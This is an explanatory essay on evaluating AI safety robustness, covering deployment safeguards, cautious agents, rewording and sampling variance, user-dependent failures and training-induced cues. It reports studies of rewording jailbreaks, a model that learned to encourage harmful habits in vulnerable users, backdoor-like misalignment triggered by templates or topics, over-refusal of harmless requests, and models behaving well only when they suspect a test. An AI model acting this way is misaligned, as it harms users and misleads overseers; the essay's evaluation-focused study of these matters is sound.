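In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of the book, Hurley objects that dependable treatment is not what makes friendship valuable. Suppose somebody conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour you in all circumstances, perhaps more reliably than your friends do. You might be glad of the help, but you would not have gained a friend. If Hurley is right, friendship must include something beyond actual and possible favours, such as mutual trust.

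The objection matters less for AI safety than for friendship. A conditioned stranger would make an excellent night watchman, and a customer who wants to keep files confidential doesn't need affection from B's developer. A technical barrier that stopped the developer from ever sending the template would be enough.

Benjamin Ferguson objects that a wish to be less vulnerable can't explain why we value loving other people as well as being loved. Pettit agrees, but says the argument was meant to explain only why love has to hold up in unlikely situations, not why love is valuable. Only that narrower claim matters to the customer, who already has a reason to want the files kept private.

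### Guarding a model that isn't robust

A company can make its use of B robust without removing B's flaw. Vandenburgh points out that developers can prepare for attackers either by making a model harder to fool or by keeping attackers away from its inputs. Carlsmith similarly treats an AI's safety as relative to its surroundings and abilities, and counts restricting what the AI can do as one way to achieve safety. Banks do the same with people. They limit how much a cashier can pay out without a second signature, rather than looking for cashiers no fraudster could deceive.

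A whole deployment, meaning the model together with its filters, permissions and staff, can therefore be robust even if the model alone is not. The credit then goes to whoever maintains the protection, as with the developer's filter for B.

How effective the protection must be depends on who sends the inputs. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests in B's template. In ordinary public use, it would reduce B's expected leaks from 200 per million requests to two. But an attacker can keep altering the layout until a version gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 69 attempts. The developer would need to limit the number of attempts or update the filter using the failed ones.

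Restricting what B can reach is often safer than restricting what it receives. If B has no access to the payroll, no template, however well disguised, can make it leak the payroll. B becomes less useful to the company because it can no longer answer the payroll manager's questions, but the protection no longer depends on recognising a bad input in time.

Vandenburgh notes that some inputs are very hard to guard. Anyone can post on social media, so a system that looks for automated accounts has to read whatever their owners write, and those owners have good reason to keep improving their disguises. The model itself may therefore have to withstand attack. The same applies to an assistant that reads emails from the public, since a company can hardly stop strangers from writing to it.

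### Acting cautiously when a situation is unfamiliar

Another approach is to have the model recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond safely. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that no amount of training can cover everything a system will meet, and that training examples sometimes don't show which action is right. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in the way, nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase matters. Constant human supervision would prevent mistakes but take too many people. Plaut therefore wants systems to ask for help when they are unsure, and to do nothing risky until help arrives.

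Plaut's group tested a simple version on 12 language models, using 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. Another language model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit in certain circumstances, such as when they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment couldn't show whether the gain came from the option to quit or whether any reminder about safety would have produced it. The second explanation is plausible because the tool-use experiment in *Mind the GAP* found large effects from instructions alone.

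Making a system notice that something is unfamiliar is harder. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right and collect a coin, and by the end of training it succeeded in about 95% of attempts. The coin had always been at the far right, and when the experimenters moved it, the agent jumped past it and kept going to the wall. Plaut's group then let the agent hand control to an expert. Some elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at each step, so the longer it went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. This works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm, but it would be useless if the first wrong action were the dangerous one.

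Plaut also reports mathematical results on when caution can work, starting from a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has to choose between two actions without knowing their outcomes. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't experiment to find out which is which, because a single wrong choice is permanent. This is a small version of Carlsmith's problem, but here a mentor who already knows which action is right can tell the agent.

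Let R(T) be the agent's regret after T steps, meaning how much less reward it expects than the mentor would get, and let Q(T) be how many times it asks the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can achieve:

R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0 as T grows

The agent eventually performs almost as well as the mentor and needs help on a shrinking share of steps. The guarantee also covers permanent mistakes, because if the agent had a fixed chance of ending up in Hell early on, it would lose reward at every later step, and R(T)/T could not fall to zero.

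The most important assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure this similarity perfectly. Plaut accepts that perfect measurement is unrealistic. Another result replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing for a reward of zero, and assumes that rewards never change suddenly between similar situations. B may break both kinds of assumption, because it goes from never leaking to always leaking when an ordinary question is moved into the template, which might seem a small change.

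Caution might not help with the other assistants either. B's training text probably contained many code templates, so the layout that makes it leak may seem familiar. C's leaks don't depend on the input. The number that makes D fail looks like any other long number. Caution is more promising for a flaw like that of the CoinRun agent, whose training never forced it to tell two goals apart, so it learned the wrong one. Plaut also accepts that an AI already working against its overseers would probably not ask them for help, and offers the method as part of training rather than as a way to catch such an AI.

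### When each side is right

The permissive view is strongest when nobody is selecting the inputs and each mistake does little harm. Paul Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that if no single decision can do much harm, developers can train a model on the decisions that arise and needn't anticipate the difficult ones. When the mix of inputs changes, the model may perform badly for a while. As long as the developers keep retraining it on the new inputs, it will adapt, and the total harm from its mistakes will be small.

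Suppose B handles 10,000 requests a day, and a popular programming tool raises the template's share of them to 1 in 50. B then leaks 200 times a day, or 1,400 times in the week it takes the developer to notice and retrain it. The company can tolerate this if each leak reveals the seating plan for the office party. But if a leak could reveal the passwords to its payment system, the first one might ruin the company before the developer can retrain B.

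The table lists what an evaluator should ask for in each situation. "Repairable" means the company can fix the harm at a tolerable cost before it spreads.

| How the inputs arrive | If the harm is repairable | If the harm is not repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with nothing favouring the bad inputs | A low average failure rate, with retraining when the mix changes | Safety, before release, on everything that could easily arrive |
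| Users' habits or the system's own search favour the bad inputs | Frequent checks on whether failures are becoming more common | Tests at the full strength of the search, and limits on what the system can do |
| Somebody is looking for inputs that cause harm | Quick detection and repair, with limits on repeated attempts | Safety on the worst input an attacker could send, or a barrier that keeps such inputs out |

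Carlsmith and Vandenburgh are right that a failure nobody can cause is no reason to reject a system, but Carlini is also right that the average over ordinary inputs is a poor guide once somebody can search for failures. Even then, the worst case need only include inputs the attacker could send. D passes this worst-case test against any attacker who can't factor the number.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument matters most in the right-hand column, because a model that gains new abilities may receive new inputs before anyone has tested it on them. D's developer faces a smaller version of this problem. If a leak from D would be embarrassing but repairable, the developer can wait until somebody learns to factor the number and then retrain D. If a leak would be disastrous, the developer has to arrange in advance for D to lose access to confidential files as soon as somebody learns to factor the number,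 and even that won't help if that person keeps the method secret.

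## Measuring how behaviour varies with wording, sampling and the user

Once an evaluator has decided which changes a system must withstand, they can make those changes and count the failures. They start by listing incidental features, which for an office assistant might include the layout, spelling and politeness of the request and the order of the attached files. They then write several versions of each request and check that the same answers would be safe for all of them.

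### Varying one feature, then several

Changing one feature at a time, such as moving a question into B's template, shows which feature matters but misses failures that need two features at once. If a version of B leaked only when a request was both in the template and in French, an evaluator who tried the template in English, then French without the template, would find nothing wrong.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. But six well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings from different features. At least one of those six would use the template in French. They might miss a failure that needs three features, so adding some random combinations is worthwhile. When a combination fails, the evaluator can change its features back one at a time to find which ones caused the failure.

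The evaluator also has to sample each version repeatedly, because a single bad answer could be due to the wording or to chance. If a wording fails 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that none of five samples shows the problem, and about a 1% chance that none of twenty does. When the elicitation probability (the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour) is very small, repeated sampling takes too long, and the evaluator needs other methods.

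### What to report beside the average

An average failure rate can hide a version that always fails, so the evaluator should also report the worst version and how much the results vary. Three measures help with this.

The flip rate is the share of requests that receive different decision labels, such as "refused" and "complied", across their versions and samples.

The worst-version failure rate takes the version of each request that fails most often, then averages over requests. If f(r, v) is the failure rate of request r in version v, and there are n requests, it is:

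W = (1/n) × the sum over all r of max f(r, v), with the maximum taken over v

The Safety Stability Index comes from Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*. For each request, it is the largest share of answers that received the same decision:

SSI(r) = max n(c) / N, with the maximum taken over decisions c

Here n(c) is the number of answers that received decision c, and N is the total number of answers. If an assistant refuses a request 15 times out of 20 and complies the other five times, the index is 0.75. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

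Suppose an evaluator writes 50 requests in 20 layouts each, including B's template, and samples every version 20 times. That makes 20,000 answers, or 400 per request. The table shows what to expect from B, C and D, and from an assistant that leaks every time. Its failure rates are true rates, so measured rates would differ a little by chance. There is still no basis for predicting A's results.

| Assistant | Average failure rate | Worst-version failure rate | Flip rate | Average Safety Stability Index |
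|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.01% | About 4% | 0.9999 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One that always leaks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

B leaks whenever somebody uses the template, but its index is well above Larsen's threshold because 19 of the 20 layouts are safe. The assistant that always leaks gets a perfect index, so an evaluator has to read the index together with the failure rates.

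The flip rate depends on how many answers are sampled per request. C's would be 0.2% with 20 answers and 63% with 10,000, so two flip rates are comparable only if both tests sampled the same number per request. B's average is 5% here, compared with 0.02% in public use, because every layout counts equally here.

The worst version also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose 20 wordings of a request all fail 5% of the time, and the evaluator samples each one 20 times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one wording will appear to fail 15% of the time or more. The evaluator should therefore retest the apparent worst version with fresh samples before reporting its failure rate.

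### The same words, sampled twenty times

Larsen tested how much models' decisions vary when the wording of a request stays the same. The test used 876 harmful requests from two standard collections and four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen varied the seed, which determines the random draws, and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Each model answered every request under 20 settings (five seeds at each of four temperatures), producing 70,080 answers in all. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

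Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Higher temperatures made this more common. At a temperature of zero, the label changed between seeds for an average of 7.8% of requests, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of one. Labels were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text, with 89% of these requests below the 0.8 threshold. Larsen suggests that the models were unsure whether reproducing such text counts as harm.

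These figures overstate how often the models switched between safe and unsafe answers, because many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judging model also added noise. Two judges labelled the answers of two of the models, and when Larsen kept only the answers on which they agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. For 154 requests, one model gave word-for-word identical answers with all five seeds at temperature zero, yet the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. All four models are small, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

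Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because for one of the models three samples matched the majority label of all 20 answers 95% of the time. But a safety test shouldn't rely on the majority label, because it can hide occasional compliance. In one of Larsen's examples, a model refused a request ten times, answered partially seven times and complied three times. The majority label is "refused", and three samples would include no compliant answer about 60% of the time.

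Because the wording never changed, this experiment could find a flaw like C's but not one like B's.

### The same request in other words

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead varied the wording and set the temperature to zero. They prepared 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent these to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, received a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe answer in another. To check that this wasn't chance, they sent each request in its original form five times to two of the models. The text of the answers often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe.

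No form was the most dangerous for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on the original form, answering 14.9% of requests unsafely. But different requests failed in different forms, and 27.8% failed in at least one. An evaluator who looked for the single worst form would have reported 14.9% and missed nearly half of these requests. The worst-version failure rate should therefore take the worst version of each request separately.

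The rewordings also led the models to refuse between 6% and 18% of harmless requests that they had answered in the original form. Rewording may therefore make behaviour less predictable in general, not just less safe. One limitation is that three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software. Some indirect questions had also lost their harmful purpose, although excluding rewordings whose meaning had changed barely affected the results.

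In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 ambiguous requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They worded each request in five ways. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for 25%. Many models ran at their default temperature, so sampling may explain some of the mixed results.

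The fragility can also be concentrated in a few requests. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused and reworded each one 25 times. The models refused about 95% of the reworded requests, but 28% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one rewording that produced a partial or full answer. Whether the models answered depended more on what the request asked for than on how Heverin reworded it, and for one kind of harmful material no rewording worked.

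*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a test of four models on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The models' overall tendencies did not reliably change across 262 paraphrased questions. This is encouraging, but the average can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if ten decisions change in one direction and ten in the other.

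The best evidence on the newest models comes from a test unrelated to safety. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 86% when a model had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times.

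Some of that fall is unavoidable, because sixteen correct answers are harder to get than one. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families would have passed. The actual score was higher because the mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its samples, and these failures resemble B's. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, which is more like C. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but rarely failed on the other three.

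These results show that even the newest models can succeed on one version of a simple task and fail on a close variant. They don't show how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They also don't show how often the models cause harm.

### Why a share of variance can mislead

Researchers often summarise results like these by working out how much of the variance is due to wording. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a request has two equally common wordings, and the first never fails while the second fails 20% of the time. Score each answer 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe. The mean is 0.1, and the variance is:

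- **Total:** 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- **Between the wordings:** the average of (0 − 0.1)² and (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01
- **Within the wordings:** the average of 0 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

Every failure comes from the second wording, so there would be no failures if nobody used it. Only a ninth of the variance lies between the wordings, which understates how much wording matters.

The share of variance measures how well wording predicts an individual answer. Knowing that someone used the second wording improves the prediction only a little, because four out of five of those answers are still safe. An evaluator who wants to prevent failures needs to know where they come from, and can compare the two failure rates, 0% and 20%, to find out.

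The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. If the second wording fails only 1% of the time, the share of variance due to wording falls to about 0.5%, even though that wording still causes every failure. The share also depends on what else the evaluator varies. If they add a second, stricter judging model, the total variance will probably rise and the share due to wording will fall, even if the assistant responds to the wording as before.

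A breakdown of variance is still useful for finding combinations that matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives one for the ratings in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the prompt on its own accounted for almost none. But the combination of prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%, because changing the prompt raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. In a multilingual study of models that grade text, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) similarly found that the prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores by itself and 5.6% in combination with the judge. Testing the prompts with only one judge could have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

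The judge's instructions also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judging model with 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions. To measure how a request's wording affects behaviour, an evaluator should therefore keep the judge and its instructions the same, and ask people to check some of the labels.

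### Failures that fall on a few users

An assistant's behaviour can also depend on facts it receives about the user, so testing with one imaginary user is not enough. Suppose an assistant fails in 40% of its conversations with a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and never fails with anyone else. Its average failure rate is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8%. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 45% chance of finding no failures, while a test with 100 users from the vulnerable group would find about 40.

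*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model could come to behave like this. The researchers trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one version, the model acted as a therapist, and 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After training, it did no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

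The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out a small group of users without anyone intending it to. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden cue that switches on bad behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice.

As with B's two users, whether a safe conversation with the first assistant was lucky depends on who was having it. It was lucky for a member of the vulnerable group but not for most other users, though some of them could easily have been in that group. If the group is people who have recently been bereaved, almost anybody could join it next week, but if it is speakers of a certain dialect, most other users are unlikely ever to join it.

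A random sample may contain too few members of a small group to reveal the assistant's failures with them. A sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the public. If the assistant failed with 5% of that group, the evaluator would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures among those 20. The evaluator should therefore choose the important groups in advance, test enough users from each, and report each group's failure rate and size.

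### Changing one fact about the user

The simplest way to find out whether a fact about the user changes an assistant's behaviour is to give the assistant two profiles that differ only in that fact. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with 176 tasks for models that use software tools. Yildirim presented each task with no profile, with a short profile mentioning an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same profile plus one sentence saying the user had a mental health condition.

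On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62.3% without a profile to 55.7% with the ordinary profile and 51.9% when the extra sentence was added. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 59.5% to 50.7% and then 44.6%. Both models tended to score lower on harmful tasks when given a profile, and refusals increased on both kinds of task. Many of the differences were too small to be reliable once Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

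For both models, the job and hobbies reduced the score on harmless tasks more than the mention of a mental health condition did. If Yildirim had compared only the first and third versions, the whole drop in score would have looked like a reaction to the health condition. An evaluator therefore needs an ordinary profile as a control, because adding any text may change the result.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put short user biographies before quiz questions. Three models answered less accurately when the biography described someone from a vulnerable group, such as someone with less education or weaker English. The paper extends this by testing whether the same thing happens when dialect is the only clue to the user's background. This is probably a more realistic test, since people rarely describe themselves before asking a question.

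The effect of a user's language can differ between models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, translating the harmful requests into Chinese raised the share of unsafe answers from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 14.9% to 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company opening an office in Lyon should therefore test its own assistant in French, because French could have the opposite effect on another model.

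### When the answer ought to change

An assistant should sometimes treat users differently. If it gives the same advice about painkillers to someone with severe kidney disease and someone who is healthy, it may harm one of them.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judging model rated the answers from 1 (dangerous) to 7 (very safe). The average score was about 5 when the judge had no information about the user, and fell to about 3 when it rated the same answers for a highly vulnerable user, such as somebody with heavy debts and little support.

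The researchers tested whether users could avoid this by describing their situation. They added up to five facts to each question, chosen either because people said they would mention them or because professionals thought them important. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave when it knew nothing about the users. The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

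The same fact about a user can be relevant to one request but not to another. A mental health condition may matter when the user asks about medication, but it should not make an AI worse at booking them a meeting room. The table shows how to interpret the results of a matched test.

| | The assistant's behaviour changes | The assistant's behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The fact affects which answers are safe | Proper adaptation, if the change makes the answer safer | Failure to adapt, as in the advice about health and money |
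| The fact does not affect which answers are safe | Dependence on an incidental feature, as with the user's hobbies | Robustness to that fact |

The direction of the change matters because the manipulative model responded to a relevant fact, the user's gullibility. Gullibility is a reason to take more care with a user, but the model took less.

Uppaal and colleagues' test covers both rows. Besides the rewordings, which should make no difference, they wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of each request. A model passes only if it answers all three safely. A separate helpfulness score shows whether it passed by refusing everything. Some models with similar average safety differed considerably on this stricter measure.

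A user's claim to be an expert is harder to classify. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes a test that puts 50 safety questions to an assistant, first anonymously and then as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher, and records whether each answer includes a warning. A physician may need less explanation of a drug's side effects. But one of the questions is why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, which is just as dangerous for a physician as for anyone else. The assistant also can't verify the claim, so if calling yourself a physician is enough to remove an important warning, anyone can remove it.

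Memory raises the same problem, because many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that developers often insert these facts as a single list, so a fact from one context can affect an unrelated answer. Turning memory off would prevent this, but the assistant would also lose facts it should use. *PersistBench* (2026) reports better results from telling models to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and not to treat the user's opinions as facts.

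To test how memory affects behaviour, an evaluator can send the same request with no stored facts, with a relevant fact and with an irrelevant one. They also need to reset the memory after each sample. Otherwise it may contain earlier attempts, and the samples will no longer repeat the same input.

### Long conversations

Most safety tests consist of one request and one answer, but some users talk to an assistant for hundreds of messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that a model's safety in its first answer does not reliably predict its behaviour late in a long conversation. Single-request tests may therefore miss failures that start only after an hour of talking.

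*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The models were given 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and wrote the next reply at several points. A further experiment added earlier messages from the same conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with another 350 messages.

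Longer excerpts also contain more of the chatbot's earlier bad replies, which a model might simply imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to control for those replies and still found that another 100 messages made the model about four percentage points less likely to discourage harm. This drop is not an appropriate adaptation to a longer conversation, because a person with suicidal thoughts needs at least as much help after 350 messages as after 20.

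The exact rates are uncertain because the judging model's labels matched those of human annotators only 78% of the time. The researchers also deliberately chose harmful conversations, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Because each model continued a conversation that another chatbot had mostly written, the experiment also can't show whether the model itself would have let the conversation get so bad. To test that, an evaluator would need to run conversations from the start, with simulated users or closely supervised volunteers.

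A model can recognise a user's distress and still respond badly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares pairs of long conversations in which the user becomes equally distressed but is delusional in only one. When asked to rate the distress near the end, the models recognised it almost equally often in both. But when open-source models validated a delusional user's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was not delusional. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since a user without delusions gives a model less to confirm.

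These experiments suggest that an evaluator should vary the user and the length of the conversation together. A developer who tested only short conversations with vulnerable users and long ones with users who were well might find few problems, but would not have tested a long conversation with somebody in crisis.

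## Searching for hidden cues, including signs of a test

An evaluator can vary only the features they think of. In the earlier example, B failed in one of the 20 layouts because the evaluator had included its code template. Someone who didn't know about B's flaw would probably have varied the spelling, politeness and paragraph breaks instead, and B would have passed every time.

Testing on real requests would probably not reveal the flaw either. The template appears in 1 of 5,000 requests, so a random sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of containing it. Rewording the requests wouldn't help, because people don't usually add brackets and labels when they paraphrase a question.

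B's template is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that switches unsafe behaviour on or off. A cue can also be a subject, a phrase, or a sign that somebody is testing the system.

### Testing a suspected cue

An evaluator who suspects a particular cue can use a matched-pair test, which puts the same question to the model with and without the cue. If U is the share of sampled answers that are unsafe, the effect of the cue on question q is:

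d(q) = U(q with the cue) − U(q without the cue)

For B's template, d is 1 on every question, so a single pair is enough to reveal it. Detecting a weaker cue takes repeated sampling. If a cue raises the unsafe share from zero to 8.7%, the evaluator needs 33 samples with the cue for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. C has no cue, so its d is zero on every question. Nobody can run the test on D yet.

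Adding a cue may also change what the question asks. For example, "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?" might lead any model to mention smuggling more often than "How do I make a quick buck?" would. To allow for this, the evaluator can give the same pairs to a control model that is unlikely to have the cue, such as a copy from before the suspect training, and subtract its result:

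effect of the training = average d for the suspect model − average d for the control model

### Cues that training leaves behind

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to show how training can create cues that ordinary tests miss. They followed up an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write flawed code also praised Nazis. In this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several remedies that appear to cure it really do.

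In one experiment, the researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and harmless recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Afterwards they asked each model eight questions unrelated to recipes, in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

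After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

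The fishing-trip result is very unlikely to be chance. If the road-trip version had the same 8.7% rate, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers in 100 would be about 1 in 9,000. The dinner-party result is much weaker, because a model with a true rate of 1.4% would give no misaligned answers in 100 about a quarter of the time. But the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes, and GPT-4.1 showed the effect too, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one pair.

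Another experiment produced a model very close to assistant B. Dubiński and colleagues mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the template. With the template, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the examples were insecure code and 25.0% when 90% were. An unaltered GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the template, so the template alone does not explain the misalignment.

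Reducing the amount of bad training data weakened the cue on average, but not for every question. When the researchers offered the models one wish, some models trained on mixtures with less insecure code gave more misaligned answers than models trained on mixtures with more of it.

### Three remedies and what they left

One proposed remedy was to mix bad examples with good ones. This removed misaligned answers from the ordinary tests, but models still gave them when prompted with the template, even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code.

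The second remedy was to train the model on good conversations after it had learned from the bad examples. Training on 10,000 good conversations brought GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers close to zero on the ordinary questions. With the template, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. This is a large improvement, but it makes the remaining problem harder to find. Even an evaluator who suspected the template would need about 730 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

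The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions in the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks like something the user or developer wanted. The model is supposed to learn to follow that instruction rather than to behave badly in general, so it should behave well once the instruction is gone. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that told it to be a malicious assistant. The resulting models behaved well without a system prompt, but they gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including one that told them to be truth-seeking. Models without this training did not give misaligned answers under those prompts.

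In a stranger example, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Those 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction. The trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that formatting. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten resulting models said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time without the added instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. That instruction means the opposite of the one used in training, so the models were probably responding to the similar wording, which is an incidental feature.

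| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The sea or fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | Coding template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Coding template | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Coding template | Near zero | 0.41% |
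| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A statement that the request is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

Inoculation worked better for GPT-4.1 when the model trained on answers it had written itself. Given the exact instruction from training, it then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. It produced none when given similar or opposite instructions. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Including the model's written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

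Dubiński and colleagues think all three remedies may still be worth using, since they often reduce misaligned behaviour even when the cue is present. But a developer can't treat a clean result on ordinary questions as evidence that a remedy has worked everywhere.

In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model was still misaligned in some contexts after safety training. The training had corrected its behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic ones, where a model carries out a task over many steps. An agentic task is a more worrying cue than a fish recipe, because companies increasingly use models for such tasks. A developer who tested only conversations could release such a model after seeing excellent results.

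None of these experiments shows how common such cues are in released models. The researchers added the bad examples to the training data themselves, so they knew which cues to try. But small amounts of bad data can easily get into a large training set by accident, and most of the other data will be harmless, as it was in the experiments' training mixtures.

Whether the fish-trained model's safe answers are lucky depends on the user, as it does with B. Someone asking about a road trip could easily have asked about a fishing trip, but a company that uses the model only to sort office furniture invoices is unlikely to mention the sea.

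### When the test is the cue

A sign of a test can instead switch unsafe behaviour off. Test awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that somebody is evaluating it. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test record will be clean however badly it behaves afterwards. Unlike B's flaw, which affects few real requests, a flaw that disappears during tests could affect most of them.

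Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, s its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The failure rate that the evaluator measures is then:

R = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, never fails when it does, and fails 5% of the time otherwise. Its measured failure rate is 0.2%. If real users never make it suspect a test, its failure rate in use will be 5%, 25 times the measured rate. But if it fails 5% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, the measured rate is also 5% and the test is accurate. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the 96% figure alone whether the results are misleading.

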